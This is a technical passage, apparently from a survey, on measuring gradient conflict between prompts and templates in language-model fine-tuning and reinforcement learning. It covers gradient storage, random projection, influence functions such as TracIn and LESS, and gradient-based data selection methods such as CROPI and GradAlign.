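In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) measured all of Sadrieh's summaries on real models. They studied supervised fine-tuning with templates, which are different wordings of the same task. One template has a one-sentence premise, the question "What's the best option?" and two possible explanations, while another replaces the question with "Select the most plausible cause". The training data covered 48 datasets, with around five templates each in Sadrieh's main runs.

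They took the measurements on two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the larger model they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Every 1,000 steps, they calculated one gradient per template on the same held-out examples.

| Summary, averaged over training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.543 | 0.549 |
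| Cosine of the least similar pair | 0.294 | 0.286 |
| Sign disagreement | 57% | 64% |
| Cancellation | 20% | 18% |
| Effective number of directions | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In Sadrieh and Štefánik's results, the templates' gradients hardly conflict by the definition used here. Even the least similar pair of templates typically had gradients with a clearly positive cosine, so a small step on one template would usually help the others. Sadrieh and Štefánik nevertheless conclude that the gradients interfere and that mixing templates in a batch forces the optimiser to combine competing updates.

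Two gradients can have a positive cosine and still disagree in sign on many parameters, because parameters with large gradient entries contribute most to the cosine, whereas every parameter counts equally towards sign disagreement. For example, the gradients (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) disagree in sign on three of four parameters, but their cosine is 0.94.

The share of contested parameters also depends on the number of templates, because a parameter counts as contested if even one template's gradient has a different sign from the rest. Suppose the gradients' entries follow a normal distribution and each pair of gradients has a correlation of 0.5. The chance that n entries don't all have the same sign is then 1 − 2/(n + 1), which is 33% for two gradients, 67% for five and 82% for ten. With five gradients and a correlation of 0.54, it is about 64%. The reported 57% and 64%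 are therefore roughly what we would expect from the mean cosine, so they add little evidence of conflict.

The same is true of the other two figures. Five gradients of equal length with pairwise cosines of 0.54 have a cancellation of about 20% and about 3.2 effective directions. Their diversity is about 0.32, much closer to the minimum of 0.2 than to 1. A step along their average would improve each template about 80% as much as an equally long step along that template's own gradient.

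Sign disagreement also depends on how many gradient entries are exactly zero. On the 8B model, it was only 38% before training began, although the mean cosine was slightly lower than it was later. LoRA adds its matrices in pairs and sets one of each pair to zero at the start. This makes the gradient of the other matrix zero, so its entries can't differ in sign between prompts. Sadrieh and Štefánik left this initial measurement out of their averages.

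The differences between layers are more informative, because every layer is measured with the same number of templates. In the 8B model's attention layers, the mean cosine rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.60 in the last, and sign disagreement fell from 81% to 57%. The 1B model had a weaker version of the same pattern, with the cosine rising from 0.48 to 0.63. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that early layers respond more to the exact wording and later ones more to the meaning. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the steady trend in both models.

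### Did less conflict per batch give better models?

Sadrieh and Štefánik compared several ways of filling batches. One put every template of an example in the same batch, another used a single template per batch, and a third shuffled everything. They tested the models on 11 datasets from tasks not used in training and scored them with Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Each cell gives the average score over templates, followed by the score on the worst template.

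| Model | All templates together | One template per batch | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.531 / 0.310 |
| Llama 8B | 0.648 / 0.464 | 0.645 / 0.493 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.554 / 0.406 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.668 / 0.485 |

They recommend one template per batch or shuffling, and blame gradient interference for the weaker results of putting all templates together. The scores don't support this well. One template per batch beat all templates together on average score for only two of the four models, by 0.01 or less, and on worst-template score for only one. In a related set of runs in Sadrieh's thesis, shuffled batches gave the most accurate models in three of four cases, and one template per batch did so only on Llama 1B.

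The strategies also differ in more than the amount of conflict. A batch that contains every template of each example fits fewer different examples, which could itself hurt training. Each update combined batches from several datasets, so even the updates with one template per batch mixed different prompts. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured interference only in the runs that put all templates together, so it isn't known how much the other strategies reduced it.

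Sadrieh tested this more directly by changing how the trainer combines the templates' gradients. The method drops the smallest 20% of each gradient's entries. Then, for each parameter, it picks the sign with the greater total magnitude and averages only the entries with that sign. On the two small models, this roughly halved the variation in an example's score between templates, from 0.119 to 0.067 on Llama 1B and from 0.111 to 0.056 on Qwen 0.6B. The variation fell less on Llama 8B, from 0.034 to 0.026, and not at all on Qwen 8B. Average accuracy fell on Llama 1B but not on Qwen 0.6B. Removing sign disagreement can therefore make a model more consistent, but these results don't establish that the disagreement was reducing accuracy.

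### Are the gradients of different prompts nearly orthogonal?

Some theoretical work assumes that prompts do not conflict. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model to explain why GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps training. In this model, each possible response to a prompt has a fixed feature vector, and its probability depends on the inner product of that vector with the parameters. The paper assumes that the feature vectors of responses to different prompts are orthogonal.

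Under this assumption, the gradients of different prompts are exactly orthogonal, and a step on one prompt does not change the success probability on any other. Ge and colleagues can therefore treat each prompt as a separate problem. They prove that the division gives a better guaranteed rate of convergence when the standard deviation of the rewards, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4.

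Ge and colleagues checked the orthogonality assumption on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Before training, they compared the model's internal representations of 1,000 pairs of questions. The absolute cosine similarities averaged 0.088, and over 90% were below 0.15. They then tracked the cosine similarities between gradients for 4,950 pairs of prompts during GRPO training. These started close to zero but spread out over time, reaching a standard deviation of about 0.13 in the last phase. They conclude that the assumption describes early training well and gradually breaks down. They also propose a variant of GRPO that chooses prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards, and the guarantee they give for this variant doesn't require orthogonality.

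Even the early measurements may overstate how independent the prompts are, because noise from sampling responses pulls measured cosines towards zero. Small cosines can also add up in a large batch, as in the earlier example with cosines of −0.02. Suppose 100 gradients have equal lengths and random directions, with cosines that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.13. The sum of one prompt's cosines with the other 99 gradients then has a standard deviation of about 1.3, and a small joint step makes that prompt worse if the sum is below −1. This would happen to about 22 of the 100 prompts.

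## How can gradients with billions of entries be stored and compared?

Each entry of a gradient often takes four bytes, so one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 28 GB, and the gradients for 1,000 prompts take up 28 TB. Storing each entry in two bytes halves both figures. A thousand prompts form 499,500 pairs, and the inner product for each pair requires seven billion multiplications. A modern GPU can do that arithmetic in minutes, so the main difficulty is storing the gradients and moving them to the processor.

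Some measures can be calculated without storing every gradient. A program can calculate gradient diversity by adding each gradient to a running total, recording its squared length and discarding it. The agreement score requires a second run through the same prompts and responses, in which the program recomputes each gradient and takes its inner product with the average. Either way, the program holds at most two full gradients at a time, or 56 GB. A table of all pairwise cosines is harder to calculate within that limit, because it compares every gradient with every other.

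### Why training does not produce per-prompt gradients

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply each token's input vector a by a weight matrix W. After computing the loss, the trainer runs a backward pass through the layers to calculate an error vector e for each token, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for that token. The token's contribution to the gradient of W is the matrix eaᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is e_i a_j. A prompt's gradient for the layer is the sum of these matrices over its tokens.

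Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dr. Post-Training* that a trainer never computes each prompt's gradient separately. It puts the inputs of every token in the batch into one matrix and the errors into another, then multiplies the two to get the total gradient over all prompts in one operation. This is fast and needs memory for only one gradient, but nobody can recover each prompt's gradient from the total afterwards.

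The simplest remedy is to run one backward pass per prompt, which gives up the speed of processing prompts in parallel. The alternative is to keep each prompt's input and error vectors and calculate inner products from those. For one layer, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, give the formula

⟨G_A, G_B⟩ = Σ_t Σ_s ⟨a_t, a′_s⟩ ⟨e_t, e′_s⟩

where G_A and G_B are the two prompts' gradients for W, t runs over A's tokens, s runs over B's, and the primes mark B's vectors. Suppose each prompt has one token, with a = (1, 2) and e = (1, −1) for A, and a′ = (2, 1) and e′ = (−1, 0) for B. The inner product is 4 × (−1) = −4, the same as multiplying out the two matrices entry by entry. These prompts conflict because their inputs to the layer are similar but their errors point in opposing directions.

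*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls this the ghost dot-product and uses it to compare every pair of examples in a batch after a single backward pass. Comparing prompts in different batches takes more work. With 32 prompts per batch, each prompt is compared with 31 others at a time, so unless the program saves the vectors, it must process a prompt in at least 33 batches to compare it with the other 999.

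The method saves memory only when the text is short. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million entries and the two vectors have 8,192 entries per token, so the vectors take up less space only below 2,048 tokens. In reinforcement learning, the token count includes every response sampled for the prompt, and eight responses of 1,000 tokens each far exceed that limit. The computation also grows with the square of the length, because the formula compares every token of A with every token of B. Hu and colleagues count this extra work and find that on long texts it can exceed the work of building the gradients, although *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) describes the table of inner products within a batch as coming "for free".

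Hu and colleagues propose an order of operations that takes less computation when comparing many prompts with one fixed gradient, such as the average gradient in the agreement score. The program multiplies the fixed gradient matrix by each token's input vector, takes the inner product of the result with the token's error vector, and sums over tokens. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

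### Measuring only part of the model

Many researchers reduce the number of gradient entries instead. They calculate the gradient for a single layer or for LoRA's small added matrices, or they apply a random projection, which replaces the gradient with a much shorter list of randomly weighted sums of its entries. The table gives the storage needed at four bytes per entry.

| Gradient | Entries | One prompt | 1,000 prompts |
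|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters of a 7B model | 7 billion | 28 GB | 28 TB |
| LoRA matrices in a 1.5B model | 2.6 million | 10.6 MB | 10.6 GB |
| Random projection | 10,000 | 40 KB | 40 MB |
| Final hidden layer of an 8B model | 4,096 | 16 KB | 16 MB |

The last row comes from Barakat and colleagues, who measured conflict between mathematics prompts only in the final hidden layer. They used 4,096 entries, or about one for every two million parameters in the model. It is unclear exactly which parameters they used, because 4,096 is the layer's width and each of its weight matrices has millions of entries.

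The inner product over the whole model is the sum of the inner products over its layers, so the value for one layer can differ in sign from the total. Suppose the last layer accounts for a tenth of each gradient's squared length. If the cosine is −0.8 in that layer and 0.2 over the rest of the model, the full cosine is 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1. A small step on either prompt would then help the other, despite the conflict in the last layer. A negative value in one layer shows only that the step's change to that layer, taken alone, would hurt the other prompt.

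Researchers disagree about which layer is most informative. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues against using the last layer, because different examples have similar representations there and so produce similar gradients. Its analysis covered only models that output a single classification score. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that middle attention layers were better at identifying mislabelled training examples. They also object to averaging over layers, because opposing contributions cancel out. This cancellation may be a drawback when looking for bad data, but predicting the effect of a training step that changes every layer requires including it, because the step combines the contributions of all layers.

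Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) also found in *Select or Project?* that part of a gradient can be more useful than the whole. They used cosines between gradients from a 1.2-billion-parameter model to find which of five training examples matched a paraphrased one. Comparing full gradients gave the correct match 99.3% of the time when both the prompt and the response were paraphrases. When the model wrote its own response to the paraphrased prompt, accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance, while a selected set of layer components reached about 36%. The selected components were therefore better for finding a matching example, but that doesn't make them better for predicting the effect of a step on all parameters. The fall in accuracy also suggests that a gradient depends heavily on the response, even when the prompt's meaning stays the same.

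LoRA gradients, by contrast, can be complete. Barakat and colleagues used LoRA in a later experiment, where the gradient had 2,637,824 entries. Training changed no other parameters, so those entries were enough to calculate the first-order effect of one prompt on another.

LoRA gradients don't show whether the same prompts would conflict if training changed all the parameters. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + UV, where U and V are small matrices. If G is a prompt's gradient for W, its gradients for U and V are GVᵀ and UᵀG, which leave out much of G. Two prompts can agree in the part that remains but conflict in the part left out. At the start of training, U is zero and V is usually random, so the LoRA gradient is a rough random projection of G. Later, both matrices depend on the training data, so what they leave out is no longer random.

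### What random projection preserves

A random projection turns a gradient g with d entries into a list g̃ of k numbers. Each number is a sum of all d entries, multiplied by random weights from a normal distribution and divided by √k. Every prompt uses the same weights. The usual justification, which *GraSS* (2025) also cites, is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For n gradients, if k is at least a constant times log(n)/ε², then with high probability every pair satisfies

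(1 − ε)|g_i − g_j|² ≤ |g̃_i − g̃_j|² ≤ (1 + ε)|g_i − g_j|²

The projection changes every squared distance between gradients by at most a fraction ε. The number of parameters, d, doesn't appear in the condition, so a larger model doesn't need a longer list. The lemma doesn't cover influence estimates that multiply by the inverse of a curvature matrix, which describes how gradients change as the parameters move. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives separate conditions for those estimates.

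A guarantee for cosines follows from the identity ⟨u, v⟩ = (|u + v|² − |u − v|²)/4. If u and v have length 1, the two squared lengths on the right add up to 4, so changing each by at most a fraction ε changes the inner product by at most ε. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the cosine. With ε = 0.05, a true cosine of 0.9 could come out as 0.85, which hardly matters, but a true cosine of 0.01 could come out anywhere from −0.04 to 0.06, leaving its sign unknown. This is a serious problem for measuring conflict because the cosines between different prompts are often close to zero.

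If k numbers are stored per prompt, the typical error in the estimated cosine between two nearly orthogonal gradients is about 1/√k. With k = 10,000 the error is 0.01, so a cosine of −0.02 is two standard errors below zero. Detecting a cosine of −0.002 equally well would take a million numbers per prompt. With 1,000 prompts there are 499,500 pairs, and the largest error among them at k = 10,000 is likely to be about five standard errors, or 0.05, so the most negative cosines in a large table may be mostly error.

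Comparing a prompt's gradient with the sum of the others is more reliable than comparing it with each one separately. In the earlier example, prompt B's gradient had a cosine of −0.02 with each of 99 other gradients of the same length. If those 99 are orthogonal, B's cosine with their sum is −0.02 × √99, or about −0.2. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the typical error is still only 0.01. A researcher could therefore be confident that B conflicts with the rest of the batch but unsure about many of the individual pairs.

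Projected gradients take little storage but can be slow to calculate. Reducing 7 billion entries to 10,000 numbers takes 70 trillion random weights, so programs generate the weights as needed or use matrices structured to speed up the multiplication. Liu and colleagues project the input and error vectors separately, to 64 numbers each, which reduces a layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers without building the full gradient. With this method, they processed models of up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs.

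Hinterleitner and colleagues built the full gradients and projected them to 1% of their size, about 12 million numbers. This took about 158 hours, compared with about 4 hours for calculating the inner products exactly, although they needed only a few comparisons per example. On the paraphrased examples, the similarity between the projected and original cosines was about 0.999. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a typical error of only about 0.0003 for 12 million numbers.

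### A test in which projection failed

In another experiment, projection destroyed almost all the information. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, developed CROPI, a method for choosing reinforcement-learning problems by their gradients. They calculated GRPO gradients for 50 prompts on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, they listed the 10% of prompts with the most similar gradients, then checked how many stayed in the top 10% after projection.

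Projecting the full gradient recovered only about 13% of the nearest neighbours, compared with about 10% by guessing. Keeping only a random tenth of the gradient's entries before projecting raised this to nearly 80%. The pattern was the same for a model with 3 billion parameters.

With exact arithmetic, discarding entries at random could only add error. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the cause is numerical error, because they calculated with 16-bit numbers. Such numbers hold only about three significant digits, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048. A projection adds up more than a billion small terms, and many of them could be lost this way. A sum with a tenth as many terms has fewer chances for such errors. Rounding of the individual entries can't be the whole explanation, because it affects the kept entries as much as the discarded ones.

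As evidence of numerical error, Zhu and colleagues show that the projected values lie closer to zero when they discard entries first. This is weak evidence, because sums of fewer terms would be smaller anyway. Projecting the same gradients with the same random weights in 32-bit arithmetic would test the explanation directly. If numerical error is the cause, the full gradient should then recover at least as many neighbours as the random tenth. If it still recovers fewer, the projection software may be mishandling such long vectors.

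Hinterleitner and colleagues used the same software library on gradients of similar size and did not have this problem. However, they stored each entry in four bytes and projected the gradient in 113 pieces, the largest with 103 million entries, so their result is consistent with both explanations.

Even the 80% result is weak evidence about conflict, because the test covers only each prompt's most similar neighbours. A projection could preserve those neighbours while changing the signs of cosines near zero.

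### Sampling takes longer than calculating gradients

In reinforcement learning, a researcher must sample responses before calculating gradients. Zhu and colleagues timed both steps on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a batch size of 128 and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Sampling took about 320 seconds, and the forward and backward pass took about 36. Sampling is slow because the model must reread its weights from memory for each new token, whereas training processes all the tokens of a finished response together. The 36 seconds cover an ordinary training pass, which gives only the batch's total gradient, so calculating a separate gradient for each prompt would take longer.

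CROPI avoids most of the sampling by reusing responses generated before training. With these stored, calculating, projecting and comparing the gradients of 18,000 prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.6 hours on eight GPUs, or about nine minutes per thousand prompts. Generating new responses for every measurement would add far more time, which limits how many responses per prompt a researcher can average over.

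## How do influence estimates score one prompt's effect on others?

The inner product of two gradients predicts the effect of one small step, but training takes hundreds or thousands of steps. An influence estimate approximates how training on one example changed the model's performance on another, without retraining the model. The common estimates all start from the gradient inner product but differ in how they account for the rest of training.

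### The classical influence function

Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to deep learning in 2017. The method starts from a model whose parameters minimise the average loss over n training examples. It estimates how the loss on example z′ would change if a developer removed example z and trained again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the score as

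I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the curvature matrix mentioned earlier, which contains the second derivatives of the average loss. At the minimum, the gradients of all n examples sum to zero. If z is removed, the parameters move by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n until the remaining gradients sum to zero again, and the loss on z′ changes by I(z, z′)/n. A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on z′, so training on z helped, and a negative score means that training on z hurt.

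Accounting for curvature can reverse the sign of the plain inner product. In the earlier Adam example, the gradients were (0.2, 0.1) for A and (−0.1, 0.15) for B, with an inner product of −0.005. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, H⁻¹ shrinks the first entry of A's gradient to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.1. The score is then +0.01, so including A throughout training would help B, even though a small step on A would hurt it.

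The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that developers rarely train language models to convergence, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual corrections to H change what the score estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence in a neural network as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

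H is also far too large to compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it. One method, K-FAC, approximates it for each linear layer using two much smaller matrices. The crudest approximation replaces H with the identity matrix, which leaves the plain inner product.

### Adding up the steps

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't need a minimum or a Hessian. It goes through the training run and adds up the first-order effects of the steps that used z:

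TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_t η_t ⟨∇L(θ_t, z), ∇L(θ_t, z′)⟩

The sum covers every step t whose batch contained z, and η_t is the step size. Saving the parameters at every step would take too much storage, so researchers use a few saved checkpoints and assume the gradients stay the same in between. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent.

TracIn divides up the change that took place during training, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened without z. In the earlier two-prompt example, where the cosine is always −0.6, small joint steps raise both success probabilities from 0.5 to almost 1. Applied to success probability instead of loss, TracIn attributes +1.25 to B's own gradient and −0.75 to A's, which add up to B's actual gain of 0.5. But B would also have ended up close to 1 without A, so A slowed B's improvement but had almost no effect on its final success probability.

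Estimating the effect of a removal means following it through the later steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* gives the formula for removing z from a single step t of a run that ends with parameters θ_T:

η_t ∇L(θ_T, z′)ᵀ [ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ] ∇L(θ_t, z)

Each bracket describes how one later update shrinks or enlarges the difference the removal made. In the example, B's gradient is almost zero by the end of training, so the estimated effect of removing A from an early step is almost zero too.

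### LESS

LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts TracIn to instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. Its score is

LESS(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i cos( Γ(z, θ_i), ∇L(z′, θ_i) )

The developer first trains the model briefly on a small part of the data and saves a checkpoint θ_i after each pass. η_i is the average learning rate during that pass. Γ(z, θ_i) is the update that Adam would make for training example z, given Adam's running averages at that checkpoint. z′ is one of a handful of examples of the target task. The developer then fine-tunes on the data with the highest scores. As Zhu and colleagues describe, LESS reduces the number of dimensions in the gradients by training LoRA matrices and applying a random projection.

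LESS uses the cosine so that the ranking doesn't depend on gradient magnitude, which is partly determined by response length. It applies Adam's rescaling only to the training example's gradient, so A's score for B can differ from B's score for A. LESS also assumes that gradients from a short preliminary run will still be informative during the full run.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* compares influence estimates with the measured effects of removing training examples. It removes each tested example from one update, replays the rest of the run and measures the change in loss on other text. The training runs use AdamW, and the paper tests one estimate that follows AdamW's updates and one that assumes plain gradient descent. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking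 and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW estimate | Plain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the optimiser roughly doubled the correlation in most rows. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and, in tests on small image models, with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training. Unlike TracIn and LESS, both estimates track the removal's effect through later steps, but the better one still ranked examples only roughly for Llama at the two higher learning rates. The test was also easy in one respect, because every run kept the same batches in the same order and changed only one update.

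A harder test is to predict the results of separate training runs on different data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which uses 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data. For each model, the researcher adds up the influence scores of its training examples and uses the total to predict the model's loss on a test passage. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), a method that avoids the Hessian scored at most 0.11 on a 14-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, after a wide search over the method's settings.

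Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high influence scores go to the right training examples. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact, to see whether the models' knowledge of it came from those sentences. They then checked whether the same sentences scored highest in the full dataset. The top-scoring sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact. A training sentence can score highly because it shares some other feature with the test sentence.

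### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a prompt's influence depends on the current policy, because its gradient depends on how often the model solves the prompt and which solutions the model writes. Training changes both. In the two-prompt example, the inner product is −0.0375 when both success probabilities are 0.5. If A's probability rises to 0.99 while B's stays at 0.5, the inner product is about −0.0015. A score computed at the start of training would then overstate A's effect on B by a factor of about 25.

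Training on a prompt also changes the data the model learns from later. If an update on algebra problems makes the model write shorter solutions to everything, the next gradients will be computed from shorter solutions. Classical influence functions and TracIn treat the dataset as fixed, so they leave this effect out.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. They studied Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that usually estimates advantages with a second trained network. In each round, the model generates a batch of data and trains on it, so within the round the data are fixed. They score each record in the batch by the inner product of its training gradient with the gradient of a target function:

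f(θ) = average of A(s, a) log π_θ(a | s) over the batch

Here, a is an action, s is the situation in which the model took it, and A is the estimated advantage. In the language-model experiments, a record is a prompt with one response. Because the target comes from the same batch, the score is close to an agreement score for single records. A negative score means a step on the record would work against the batch as a whole.

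Hu and colleagues then discard some of the negative records before training. On games and simulated control tasks, this matched the performance of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while discarding records at random made training worse. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, they discarded about half of the data and cut the total running time by roughly three quarters. Discarding every negative record was often worse than discarding only some, probably because the effects of individual records don't simply add up.

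The most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, they included bad moves with positive advantages and good moves with negative ones. The negative inner products there reflected a faulty training signal rather than a conflict between two correctly graded prompts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't be clearly interpreted as estimates of what would have happened without a record.

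*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the estimate over several rounds. It starts with the small parameter shift that removing a record would cause. Each later update changes this shift through the curvature of the loss, as in supervised training, and through the different data that the shifted model would generate. In a simulated Moon landing, some records that looked harmful within their own round turned out to help later.

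Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining on two simulated robot tasks with parts of the data removed, letting the model generate new data in the second of two rounds. TracIn had linear datamodeling scores of about 0.06 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 and 0.22 for the new method. Leaving out the effect on later data made almost no difference, but two rounds gave that effect little time to build up. They say it may matter more in other settings.

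### Reusing stored responses

CROPI, the method that Zhu and colleagues developed for choosing reinforcement-learning problems, recalculates its scores during training but doesn't sample new responses for them. It uses K responses to each prompt that the starting model wrote before training. For a prompt x with stored responses y₁, …, y_K, the estimated gradient is

ĝ(x) = (1/K) Σ_k (1/|y_k|) Σ_t ρ_{k,t} A_k ∇ log π_θ(y_{k,t} | x, y_{k,<t})

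The inner sum runs over the tokens of response y_k, which has length |y_k| and GRPO advantage A_k. The weight ρ_{k,t} is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model, so tokens whose probability has risen get more weight.

Weighting whole responses would correct exactly for the change in policy, but the weights would vary enormously. If the current model makes each token of a 500-token response 1% more likely, the weight for the response is about 145. Weighting tokens separately avoids this, but it ignores the changed probability of the text before each token, so the estimate is reliable only while the model stays close to where it started.

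CROPI scores a prompt by the cosine between its projected gradient and the summed gradient of up to 100 validation problems. If there are several validation sets, it ranks the prompts on each one and adds up each prompt's reciprocal ranks. It then trains with GRPO on the top 10% of prompts for 100 or 200 steps, rescores all the prompts and chooses again.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a pool of 47,000 mathematics problems. They took the validation problems from the GSM8K and MATH test sets and left them out of the final evaluation. The table gives the average accuracy on the remaining test problems. Before training, this average was 64.24%.

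| Training problems | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 68.04 | 69.42 |
| Random 10%, chosen again in each phase | 67.29 | 68.04 |
| Top 10% by influence, scored once | 68.56 | 68.70 |
| CROPI | 69.49 | 70.26 |

When problems were selected once, using scores from the start of training, the model was ahead of full-dataset training at 500 steps but gained almost nothing afterwards. CROPI, which rescores the problems in each phase, kept improving, which suggests the original scores were out of date. Getting different problems in each phase can't fully explain CROPI's improvement, because a model trained on new random problems in each phase did worse than the one trained on a single influence-based selection. The differences are small, though, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs.

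CROPI's speed advantage was larger. Full-dataset training took 2.66 times as many steps to reach the same performance, and 2.16 times as long when CROPI's scoring time is included. Over a longer run of 2,000 steps, CROPI peaked at 71.05% after 1,130 steps, while full-dataset training peaked at 70.17% after 1,790.

### How well do stored responses replace fresh ones?

Zhu and colleagues compared gradients from stored and fresh responses after 200 steps of CROPI training. They used 50 problems that both the starting model and the trained model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. For 40 of the 50, the cosine between the two gradients was above 0.6. For each problem, they then listed the 10% of problems most similar to it, once using each kind of gradient. The two lists shared only 28.8% of their entries, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

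These results are compatible because a stored gradient can have a cosine of 0.6 with the fresh gradient and still contain a large error. If both gradients have length 1, the stored gradient is 0.6 times the fresh gradient plus a perpendicular part of length 0.8. Suppose another prompt's gradient has a cosine of −0.1 with the fresh gradient and +0.1 with the perpendicular part. Its cosine with the stored gradient is then 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.02, so the conflict no longer appears in the measurement.

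It is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the age of the responses. Two sets of eight fresh responses would also give different gradients, and comparing those gradients would show how much mismatch to expect from sampling alone.

Using stored responses can also make lost abilities harder to detect. If the starting model's stored responses to a prompt are all correct, the prompt's estimated gradient is zero throughout training. With eight responses, this happens about two-thirds of the time for a prompt with a success probability of 0.95. If the model later starts to fail on such a prompt, fresh responses would include some of the failures, but the gradient estimated from the stored responses would still be zero.

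### Sampling fresh responses

Every ten training steps, GradAlign, from Yang and colleagues, takes a new pool of candidate problems, samples new responses to them from the current model, and calculates a GRPO gradient for each problem. It does the same for a small set of trusted validation problems and averages their gradients. It then ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between their gradients and this average, and in most of the experiments it trains on the top quarter.

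Yang and colleagues chose fresh responses because a model can develop behaviour during training that its old responses don't contain. In their standard setup, each selection uses 16 responses to each of 5,120 candidate problems and up to 200 validation problems, about 85,000 in total. Training on the 1,280 selected problems then uses 128 responses to each, about 164,000 in total. They estimate that the selection adds about 65% to the computation.

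The coin-flip test of GradAlign used an 8-billion-parameter model and gave random rewards to half of the training problems. It compared GradAlign with random selection, choosing problems with success rates closest to 50%, and the method from *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compares each problem's gradient with those of the other training problems. Test accuracy is the average on competition mathematics problems after 100 training steps.

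| Selection method | Corrupted problems at step 0 | Corrupted problems at step 100 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |
| LearnAlign | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 37.2% |
| Success rate nearest 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |

At the start, GradAlign selected about 41% of the clean problems and 9% of the corrupted ones. By step 100, it selected 35% and 15%. Stale scores can't explain this change, because GradAlign had just recalculated them. The model may have already learned much of what it could from the clean problems, which would leave their gradients shorter and noisier.

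Yang and colleagues also tested whether GradAlign could find a rare kind of problem. They mixed 4,000 problems from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, into a pool with 30,000 others. They used Countdown problems for validation and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the top 5% of candidates. Countdown problems made up 11.8% of the pool, but 92.9% of GradAlign's first selection and 62.1% of its selection at step 50. The model then solved 34.0% of the test problems with GradAlign, compared with 28.2% with LearnAlign and 10.4% with random selection. Using 10 validation problems instead of 100 lowered GradAlign's result only slightly, to 32.7%.

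GradAlign's advantage was smaller on a large set of problems collected from the web, where it averaged 47.1% over several tests and random selection averaged 45.0%. With random selection, accuracy on competition mathematics started to fall after about 120 steps, but the comparison doesn't show which training problems caused the loss.

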